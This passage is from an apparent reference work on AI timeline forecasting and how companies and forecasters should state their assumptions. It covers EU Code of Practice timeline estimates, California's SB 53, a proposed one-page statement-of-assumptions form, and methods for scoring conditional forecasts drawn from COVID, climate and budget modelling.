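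A suitable list of growth inputs appears elsewhere in the chapter. When analysing a risk, companies gather background information by methods that include forecasting general trends. Samwald and colleagues give algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy as examples of these trends. A company that has already forecast all four for its risk analysis could attach them to its timeline estimate with little extra work. The chapter also requires an appropriate number of scenarios for each systemic risk, in appropriate detail, but does not link them to the dates in the timeline estimate.

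The estimate is partly a statement of intent because it concerns the company's own models. If a company plans to stop training before its models reach the second tier, it can honestly give a later date than its engineers could achieve. The AICPA's definition of a forecast covers such plans, since it includes the actions a company expects to take as well as the conditions it expects to face. The Code requires companies to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence decisions to proceed with a model, but it doesn't tie that description to the date. A careful company would disclose its plans along with what its engineers could achieve.

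Companies may also base their estimates on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". Pooling lets them share a date without revealing any one company's plans, but it also hides the earliest expected date, which is probably what an official most wants to know. If three companies expect to reach the next tier in 6, 12 and 24 months, the median is 12 months, but the first model is expected in 6. The pooled date is even less informative if one company assumed no slowdown and another allowed for one.

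Companies must keep the framework up to date, reassessing it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have grounds to think it has become inadequate. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, so officials can see when a date has moved. Measure 1.1 does not require companies to compare old estimates with what happened.

The European AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The public may see much less, because the Code protects commercial secrets and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. Researchers outside government therefore usually can't tell whether a company made no estimate or withheld it.

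### If the estimate is missing

The European Commission says that signing the Code is voluntary and creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not mention timelines. A company that signs and then omits its estimate has broken a commitment, and the AI Office can ask for the missing document. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches connected with the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether a missing date alone could lead to a fine.

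A company can also avoid the commitment altogether. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter report, counts 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the timeline estimates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then have to demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way.

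The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these rules, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An official could use such a request to ask what rate of compute growth a company assumed. That would make one vague sentence in the Code more specific, and much closer to the questions an accountant asks.

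The answers may still be hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that the companies largely wrote. Companies decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and no rule makes them disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification that would reveal such choices without dictating them. The classification could include timeline assumptions, since a company also chooses which past growth rate to extend.

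### What company frameworks contain

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes precautions. The sections that define these levels and explain how Google assesses models give no date for reaching the next level. This doesn't show that Google has broken the Code, because the AI Office may hold a fuller document than the public one.

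Google's framework depends on a forecast. Google sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to warn it when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. To place a threshold, it has to assume how fast models will improve in the meantime. Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of eight hours and assessments take place every six months. The threshold has to be about 4.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, but two hours if it doubles every three months. Google describes checking whether the rate of progress has made its safety margin too small, but doesn't give the rate it assumes.

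METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". One of its example tiers covers a model that can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or that makes researchers more than twice as fast. The eight-hour test suits a trend-based forecast well. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in early 2025, about 2.1 doublings short of eight hours. A company starting there would have estimated 15 months to reach the tier if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or eight and a half months if it doubled every four. Both estimates also assume that METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, resemble machine learning projects.

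Google's nearest equivalent is a model that has contributed to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but Google gives no figure for "substantially". METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9. A company with that speedup might have reached Google's level, but it would fall just short of a threshold that required progress to double. Two companies could therefore publish the same date for "the next tier" and mean quite different systems. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed its threshold.

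Some frameworks also contain institutional assumptions about rivals. When deciding whether a release adds much risk, Google may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. At a meeting of signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed clauses that let a company go further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards. If a company has such a clause, its timeline estimates depend on what it expects its rivals to do, and it should probably say so.

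The frameworks are generally fairly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored only a little over half. The grades cover risk management as a whole and don't separately measure how well companies state forecasting assumptions, but companies are unlikely to do this much better than the rest. The Code may be partly responsible, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for offering too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system.

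### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of compute to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, describes this as one of its key requirements. Developers must explain, among other things, how they set the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they test whether a model has reached them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

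SB 53 doesn't require developers to estimate when their models will cross those thresholds. It does require them to publish their frameworks, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security, whereas the Code's timeline estimates go to European officials rather than the public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, follows the Californian law closely and also has no timeline requirement.

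In its November 2025 version of the template, METR marked which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53, so that a company could write one document for both. A company that does this must decide whether to show Californians the dates it gives EU regulators.

### What AI forecasters can borrow

Any willing forecaster can adopt many of these features. A forecaster can label projections as such, cover a fixed list of subjects, explain what would change if the most important assumption failed, and date the result. Readers can check for all of these without access to the forecaster's data.

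An accountant's opinion that the assumptions are reasonable is much harder to reproduce for an AI forecast. The bakery's accountant can examine sales at its existing shops and see how similar chains have fared. Nobody has comparable records for moving from one AI risk tier to the next, and researchers still disagree about whether recent time horizons double every three months or every seven. An auditor could confirm that a company took its doubling time from METR, but not that the trend would continue at that rate.

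| Feature | What it depends on | Available in AI forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for forecasts and projections | Agreed definitions | Yes |
| A list of subjects to cover | Someone to write the list | Yes |
| A common legal baseline | A body that others will follow | Only by agreement |
| The change that would overturn the result | An explicit model | For trend-based forecasts |
| An opinion that the assumptions are reasonable | An independent auditor and a settled method | No |

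METR's work at Anthropic came closest to an audit, although Anthropic could redact the report. A financial auditor who can't get the evidence can refuse to give a clean opinion, and the company may then lose its loan. An AI company that refused a review by METR would face no comparable consequence.

Auditors could still do useful work before anyone settles the method. The Code requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, including *risk assurance*, which means checking that the other arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes risk assurance as the part of its commitment most in need of clarification. Assurance staff could start by comparing the company's timeline estimate with its budget. Suppose the finance department expects compute to grow fourfold a year and the safety team assumes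 it will only double. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the safety team's assumption would make the wait for the next tier twice as long. An auditor could see that the two assumptions conflict without knowing which is right.

Companies may also hold back because a failed forecast could embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit. American securities law has a *safe harbour* that generally protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company identified the statement as a forecast and named the important factors that could make it wrong. Congress made clear in 1995 that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. The Code has a milder version, in which signatories recognise that information they give the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change", but they don't have to provide anything specific in return. A rule like the American one would give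 AI companies a reason to name specific risks, for example by writing "if we can't secure power for our second site, add nine months".

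## Writing the statement of assumptions

A *statement of assumptions* lists a forecast's conditions, their probabilities and their effect on the result. It should fit on one page, since few officials will read a longer one.

The form below is this reference's own proposal. Most of its items have precedents in accounting, climate reporting or intelligence work, but no standards body or forecasting group has adopted the form. The last column gives invented answers for the forecast about month-long software projects.

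| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and date | An event that a stranger could check, with a deadline | By 31 December 2028, an AI system completes at least half of a published set of software projects that each take a skilled person 167 hours |
| 2. Kind of claim | Scenario, projection or probabilistic forecast, and whether it is conditional | Probabilistic forecast: 60 per cent if no event in item 5 happens |
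| 3. Growth assumptions | Rate, source and duration | The time horizon is 16 hours at the start of 2027 and doubles every four months (Kokotajlo's view of the trend in April 2026) until the end of 2028 |
| 4. Institutional assumptions | What you expect, and what you hold fixed | Expected: investors pay for fourfold growth in compute each year. Held fixed: today's waiting times for power |
| 5. Events excluded | Each event, with a threshold | A decision or a war stops training at every leading company for more than three months |
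| 6. Probability of each main condition | A number or a range | No event in item 5: 70 per cent. Investors keep paying: 90 per cent (already counted in the 60) |
| 7. Effect of reversal | The new result for each assumption that would move the headline by more than a declared amount | Declared amount: 10 percentage points. Event in item 5: 10 per cent. Investors stop paying: 35 per cent. Doubling time of seven months: 40 per cent |
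| 8. Triggers for revision | Observations that would make you reconsider, and the date of the next review | New tests put the doubling time above six months, or every leading company agrees to a pause. Next review: July 2027 |

Items 2, 6 and 7 give an unconditional forecast of 45 per cent by the law of total probability. The forecaster should print this beside the conditional forecast of 60 per cent.

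Item 1 needs more care than it seems to. After METR published its study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz listed six events that people may mean by AI "timelines", ranging from an AI system having a particular ability to everyone dying. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with three warnings from well-known researchers. One is about an intelligence explosion in 2027, another is about a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months, and the third is about evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Readers can't tell from these warnings whether the researchers agree.

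Item 8 is useful even though forecasters, who can revise whenever they like, will be tempted to skip it. In August 2026, even the fastest of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Suppose the group had promised to reconsider if anyone credible reported a 1.5-fold speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least that much about six weeks before METR's study appeared. A company's estimate of its own progress is weaker evidence than METR's, but it would have been enough to start a review.

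### Which assumptions belong on the page

Any forecast depends on thousands of assumptions, and listing them all would hide the few that matter. A forecaster can shorten the list by including only the assumptions that, if reversed, would change the headline result by more than a declared amount. Reversing a growth rate means substituting the most plausible rival figure, and reversing an assumption about an event means supposing that the opposite happens.

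Suppose the forecaster declares six months. A time horizon that doubles every four months would take 13.5 months to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours. The table shows how ten reversals would change that figure. The delay from a blockade is invented. The delay from slower compute comes from the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which halving the growth of compute doubles the doubling time.

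| Assumption | Reversed | Delay | On the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 4 months | It doubles every 207 days | 9.5 months | Yes |
| It starts at 16 hours | It starts at 8 hours | 4 months | No |
| A working month is 167 hours | It is 200 hours | 1 month | No |
| The projects resemble METR's tasks | They involve operating software by sight, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter | 21 to 27 months | Yes |
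| Compute grows fourfold a year | It doubles each year | 13.5 months | Yes |
| No long pause | Every leading company stops for a year | 12 months | Yes |
| No short pause | One company stops for two weeks | Half a month at most | No |
| No blockade of Taiwan | A blockade | 3 years | Yes |
| No new duty to report incidents | Such a duty | Almost none | No |
| Export controls on China stay | The United States lifts them | Little, for the best system anywhere | No |

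Five of the ten assumptions stay in the statement. A declared amount of three months would add the starting horizon, and ten months would remove the doubling time. The right amount depends on what readers will do with the forecast. A ministry that sets its budget once a year can probably ignore anything that moves the date by less than six months. An author could declare a large amount to leave out an awkward assumption, but readers would notice an amount as large as two years in a forecast for 2028.

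Taken literally, the test would also require every forecaster to write down the assumption that no large asteroid hits the Earth. Accountants avoid this problem by leaving out the assumption of continued peace unless there is a reasonable possibility of war. An AI forecaster could leave out any event with less than a 1 per cent chance of happening before the deadline. The chance that at least one of ten such events happens might be nearly 10 per cent, so the form should end with a line such as "anything else that could stop development: 5 per cent".

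Reversing assumptions one at a time can miss the effect of two being false together. If a company can buy chips from either of two suppliers, losing one might delay it by a month, while losing both might delay it by two years. The forecaster should therefore also reverse assumptions together if a single event could make them all false.

The assumed speed-up of research by AI has passed this test twice in the AI Futures Project's own work. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, METR's evidence on the same question moved the group's dates earlier. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that could replace a company's whole human research staff, went from about 2030 to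 2027. The group should therefore put this speed-up first in any statement of assumptions it publishes.

### The November 2026 forecast on the form

The AI Futures Project published its update on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's study. In it, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, will arrive before 2028.

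The update starts from METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold speed-up, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. They then use several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date |
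|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent improvement in AI's judgement about which ideas are worth trying, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their output, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | The extra help with research from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is itself rising | July or December 2027 |
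| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software, assuming that this can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only those runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The six dates are close together, but they aren't independent evidence. Labour uplift depends on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are often wrong, and one version of the method based on the capabilities index uses the same estimates. The automation levels come from Anthropic, and the February date depends on METR's work there. If progress at Anthropic turns out slower than it looked, several of these dates will move later together. The February date moves later when Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs that also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach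 1.7.

The next table compares the form with the opening of the post, which runs as far as the results of these methods. Most readers will stop there. The post also has a footnote to its words about a slowdown and a later section on all-things-considered forecasts, so anyone planning around the forecast should check both before deciding that the forecasters left something out.

| Item | What the opening contains | Filled? |
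|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Two defined systems, one during 2027 and the other before 2028 | Yes |
| Kind of claim | A conditional forecast, with a percentage for the second system but only "likely" for the first | Partly |
| Growth assumptions | The source and shape of each trend, but few rates and no durations | Partly |
| Institutional assumptions | Nothing about investment, chips or power | No |
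| Events excluded | A "substantial deliberate slowdown", with no threshold for "substantial" | Partly |
| Probability of each condition | None | No |
| Effect of reversal | Dates under different assumptions about the speed-up, but none for a slowdown | Partly |
| Triggers for revision | An invitation to report mistakes | No |

This statement is better than those in most forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues wrote it quickly because they thought the matter urgent. But the range of 35 to 65 per cent needs a brief explanation, because it could mean that one forecaster says 35 and another says 65, or that all of them are unsure within that range.

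The most important gap is the probability of a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing AI development, which listed five things that legislation should include and described steps the company had already taken alone. Suppose "likely" means 65 per cent if there is no substantial slowdown, and that such a slowdown would rule out a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A reader who puts the chance of a slowdown at 10 per cent should then give the system about a 59 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, while a reader who puts it at 40 per cent should give it a 39 per cent chance and would be right to call it unlikely.

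Naam's report could supply the reversal line. He reports that, between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. If he is right that benchmarks exaggerate progress on messy research, the 2027 dates are probably too early. In a completed form, the reversal line would begin "If real research speeds up half as much as the benchmarks suggest" and then give a date.

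### A scenario beside a forecast

Many forecasters also want to tell a story. Lifland explained the attraction in his AXRP interview: even an unlikely story offers specific hypotheses to think about. Authors can publish both if they put them on separate pages with separate labels. The forecast page has the form and no story, and the story begins with a label of its own:

> This scenario describes one way that AI could come to do month-long software projects. In the scenario, this happens in March 2028, about six months before our median date. We have not estimated the probability of the whole scenario. Our forecast is on page 1.

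Readers are likely to remember the story's date, so the label has to show how that date relates to the median. No other number should appear on both pages. Even without a story, readers can come to treat a forecast as a scenario. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility, and he advises against any plan that would fail if it came later.

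A condition should also appear in the same sentence as its number. Paul Christiano is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Because the condition and the estimate are in one sentence, anyone quoting the estimate alone would have to cut the condition deliberately. He also thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high under realistic policies, but "exceptionally high" isn't a number, so readers can't tell how much those policies would help.

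The AI Futures Project followed this rule in the body of its update but not in the title, which is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo used nearly the same words when he announced it, and Mother Jones quoted him. The magazine could hardly have kept a condition that was missing from the sentence it quoted. A better headline would be:

> AI will probably be able to replace AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments slow it down, forecasters say

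This names the event the group forecast. "Intelligence explosion" usually means the rapid self-improvement that might follow such a system. The new version is much longer, and an editor will want to shorten it. The editor can cut "Forecasters say" if the first line of the article names the forecasters, but cutting the words after "unless" would change the forecast that the headline reports.

### Objections to requiring a statement

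Companies already fill their accounts with assumptions that could describe any business, and statements of assumptions in forecasts might become just as generic. The form makes this harder because several items require numbers. The effect of reversal is the hardest item to answer generically, since an author has to recalculate the forecast to fill it in. An editor can also check whether a sentence would be equally true in a rival's forecast, as "We assume continued investment" would be. Some authors will still copy METR's latest doubling time without thinking, but readers will be able to see that ten forecasts share one source.

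Forecasters might also use their conditions as excuses, blaming any brief pause for a wrong date. The threshold in item 5 prevents this if the forecaster sets it in advance. The written probability in item 6 discourages it, because a forecaster who gave a slowdown a 5 per cent chance and then blames one for a wrong date has to admit that the slowdown was a surprise. Without a written probability, critics can also be unfair to forecasters. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to declare that everyone who thought superintelligence was possible in 2027 is discredited if the year passes normally. He thinks such forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he gave Donald Trump a better chance than most others did.

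Precise numbers can give a false impression of knowledge, and nobody has measured the chance that governments will pause AI. A forecaster can instead give a range and carry it through to the result. In the example form, a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an interruption gives an overall forecast of between 40 and 55 per cent. The forecaster can also write "no estimate" and leave readers to supply their own. Ranges don't fully solve the problem, because people will quote the middle and omit the ends. But a forecaster who leaves the slowdown out has in effect given it a probability of zero, a precise figure that is much less plausible than any range.

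AI companies have a more serious complaint, since a statement of growth assumptions could reveal how they make progress. Anthropic defended its redactions from METR's study partly on these grounds. But most of the form concerns growth rates, which a company can usually reveal without revealing what causes the growth. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and suggested using the measure to follow and pace AI progress. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better.) Other items, such as the size of next year's data centres, are harder to share. The company could give these to a regulator and write "withheld" on the public form, along with how far the forecast date would move if the hidden assumption failed, so that readers know how much the forecast depends on it.

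Authors working alone or in small groups have less time than companies, but the essentials don't take long to write. In a few sentences, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* forecasts the best time horizon at the end of 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. The forecast raised the median to 24 hours in case the trend had become faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours early in 2026. Because the reasoning was written down, the author and readers could see which assumption to question first.

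Scott Alexander gave a fuller statement in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, after somebody misrepresented his views. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then lists factors that could bring it sooner, such as AI speeding up its own development, or delay it, such as a shortage of compute from about 2028. His reasons for a later date are mainly technical. He discusses regulation when estimating how long AI will then take to spread through the economy, so he could add a sentence on whether his AGI dates allow for a pause.

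Software can help with the rest. An author with a small budget could get a first list of assumptions from an AI forecaster, whereas hiring superforecasters to study a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent and listed what would have to go right, including the biology, the funding, public willingness to use the treatments and a reliable way to count colds.

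Filling in items 6 and 7 this way would be riskier, because the effect of reversing an assumption is a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think the best human forecasters are still ahead.

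### A duty for some and a norm for the rest

A legal duty makes most sense for AI companies, because they know things about their own progress that outsiders can't find out, and they gain or lose money depending on what others expect. Mother Jones points out that even METR's access to a company currently depends on that company's policy. Companies' voluntary forecasts also tend to be imprecise. Anthropic left an outsider, writing for Redwood Research, to define its prediction of powerful AI, and that writer also wanted intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

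If companies had to complete a form whenever they published a forecast, they might respond by publishing none. The duty should therefore apply to forecasts that companies have to make anyway, such as the timeline estimates in the European Code of Practice, and to those they use to persuade investors or governments. It need not cover an executive's guess in an interview.

Official bodies have no trade secrets to protect, although they may have to withhold intelligence. Their forecasts can justify taxes and restrictions on people who had no part in the forecasting, and they have enough staff to write a one-page statement. Enforcement could also be simpler than for companies, since a finance ministry could refuse to consider any funding request that relies on an AI forecast with no statement of assumptions.

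A legal duty on academics, bloggers and small research groups would do more harm than good, because it would restrict speech and probably discourage the outsiders who test the companies' claims. Funders and editors could ask for the form instead, and forums could offer it as a template. Authors could still ignore it, including influential ones such as the AI Futures Project. But that group recently started stating its slowdown condition beside its main forecast without any law requiring it, which suggests that a norm can work.

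## Scoring a forecast whose assumptions did not hold

Suppose a forecaster writes that AI will probably do month-long software projects by the end of 2028 unless companies slow development. In 2027 every leading company stops training for six months, and AI still can't do these projects by the deadline. The forecast was neither right nor wrong, because it covered only futures without a pause. The forecaster can blame the pause, a critic can reply that the date was always too early, and the outcome fits both explanations. Forecasting platforms usually cancel a conditional question when its condition fails. This is fair, but someone who attaches a demanding enough condition to every forecast may never be scored.

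A forecaster with a model can run it again with the inputs that actually occurred. The difference between the published forecast and the new run is the *assumption error*. The difference between the new run and the outcome is the *model error*. Economists do something similar, and *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026) lists splitting up past forecast errors as one of four uses of scenarios.

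Suppose a forecaster assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and so predicts two doublings in 14 months. Compute then grows half as fast as assumed. In the compute model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon also grows half as fast, so rerunning the forecast with the actual compute growth gives one doubling. Testers measure 1.4 doublings.

| | Doublings in 14 months | Horizon, starting from 16 hours |
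|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 2 | 64 hours |
| New run with the actual growth of compute | 1 | 32 hours |
| Outcome | 1.4 | 42 hours |

The assumption made the forecast one doubling too high, and the model made it 0.4 doublings too low. The errors partly cancel, so a critic who compares the forecast with the outcome sees an error of only 0.6 doublings.

That critic would probably tell the forecaster to expect slower progress. Suppose the forecaster agrees and cuts every later forecast to 70 per cent of the model's output. If compute growth then recovers, the next forecast will be 1.4 doublings in 14 months, even though the model has just underestimated progress, which is no reason to expect fewer than two. Errors can also cancel completely. If testers had measured two doublings, the forecast would have looked perfect even though the assumption and the model were each wrong by a full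 doubling.

The model error of 0.4 may have arisen because AI sped up research in a way that the model leaves out, or because slower compute growth reduces progress less than the model implies. The error may also be noise, since METR's error bars usually cover about one doubling in each direction. Several errors in the same direction would be much better evidence against the model than one.

The score for a probability forecast can also be split between its assumption and its conclusion. The forecaster who filled in the example form gave an interruption a 30 per cent chance, and gave the system a 10 per cent chance of arriving despite one. The forecaster therefore gave a 27 per cent chance (30 per cent of 90 per cent) to an interruption happening and the system not arriving. The *logarithmic scoring rule* takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect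 score is zero. If that combination happens, the score is −1.31. Nearly all of the penalty, −1.20, comes from giving the interruption only a 30 per cent chance, and the other −0.11 comes from giving the system some chance of arriving despite one.

### Keeping the weeks when the assumptions held

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave research teams the same scenarios and asked them to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. Each round after the first had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams ran their own models, and the hub pooled the results. It published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022.

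Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the scenarios and the models separately. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 factors in the scenarios, and for 14 of those the true value mostly lay between the two assumed levels. New variants caused the largest departures from the scenarios. In seven of the 14 rounds, events diverged far from the assumptions because the dominant variant changed. Unexpected variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projections. The hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

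Howerton and colleagues scored the models only on weeks in which a scenario was still close to reality. They dropped 79 of 400 weeks because an unexpected variant had become dominant, then kept the closest scenario or scenarios for each remaining week. This left 292 combinations of a scenario and a week, or 31 per cent of the total. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The hub's pooled intervals did so about 79 per cent of the time, and those of a typical single model only about 40 per cent. Unexpected variants don't explain this overconfidence, because Howerton and colleagues had already excluded the weeks those variants dominated.

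The Delta wave in 2021 shows why assumptions should be checked separately from projections. Two rounds of projections included Delta, and their assumptions about how easily it spread were roughly right, but they still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than modelled and that people changed their behaviour when cases fell early in the summer. Without checking the assumptions, the teams could easily have blamed the miss on a wrong assumption about the variant.

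Projections should be most accurate when their assumptions are closest to reality. Howerton and colleagues tested this in 42 comparisons, one for each round and type of outcome, and it held in only 24. In the others, the hub's projections were sometimes accurate because errors cancelled out, as they did for the forecaster who made two errors of a full doubling each.

Selecting weeks this way discards more than two-thirds of the projections, and the remaining weeks still differ somewhat from the scenarios. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the observed inputs might measure the models' quality better, but they didn't do this. They also lacked the data to check the assumptions about distancing rules and other restrictions, which were the hub's main institutional assumptions.

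In its last four rounds, the hub wrote a possible new variant into the scenarios, and the evaluators judged that those projections remained valid throughout. An AI forecaster could likewise publish one forecast with a pause and one without, instead of excluding pauses. If a pause then happened, the forecast that assumed one could still be scored.

### Correcting climate models for actual emissions

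Climate projections can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Modellers express emissions and other influences as a *forcing*, the change they cause in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 old projections, the earliest from 1970, with what happened afterwards. They first compared warming over time, as a newspaper would. Then they compared the warming for each unit of forcing, using this formula:

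implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 in the formula is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming a model implies by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. If a model projects 0.5 degrees of warming from one extra watt per square metre, its implied response is 1.85 degrees. The formula can be applied without rerunning the models, which is useful because some of them are half a century old.

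Ten of the 17 projections of warming over time were consistent with observations, meaning that the difference between projected and observed warming could plausibly be zero. The number rose to 14 after the correction for forcing. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* reproduces both comparisons for some of these models.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA. Its middle scenario, which the group considered perhaps the most plausible, gave about 54 per cent more warming than occurred, and critics have cited this to argue that climate models exaggerate. But forcing in that scenario rose 27 per cent faster than it actually did. The projection therefore gave about 21 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Wrong inputs account for a little more than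 half of the excess. Some of the rest arises because the model results are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations at sea are of water, which warms more slowly than air.

The correction can also show that a forecast was right by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the climate responds to forcing without the delay caused by the oceans, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. These errors offset each other, and the projected temperatures were about right. One of these projections, from 1970, matched the observed warming, but no longer did once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing.

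The formula stops working when the actual inputs are very different from the assumed ones. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. The projection uses the same physics as the middle scenario but fails the corrected test because the oceans keep warming after the forcing levels off. A correction based on steady growth in compute would be just as unreliable after a ban on training, when researchers might keep improving existing systems.

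Even when a forecast's assumed inputs are close to the actual ones, someone has to establish what the actual inputs were. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, the same amount of climate forcing can have different effects depending on its source, and the actual forcing is still uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. Outsiders know even less about how much compute AI companies use.

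### How the CBO sorts its errors

The CBO's baseline leaves out future laws. Before the agency scores a projection, it adds the estimated effects of any laws passed since, so that decisions by Congress don't count as forecasting errors. When it revises a projection, it sorts the changes into three categories. *Legislative* changes come from new laws, *economic* changes come from a new outlook for growth, prices or interest rates, and *technical* changes cover everything else. These correspond roughly to a failed condition, a wrong input and an error in the model.

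In January 2001 the CBO projected a total surplus of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.2 trillion, a difference of $11.8 trillion. The CBO (2011) attributed $8.5 trillion of this to legislation, including tax cuts, wars and stimulus spending, and $3.3 trillion to economic and technical factors. On those figures, even without new laws the surplus would have been only about $2.3 trillion, less than half the projection, so the legislation doesn't excuse the whole error.

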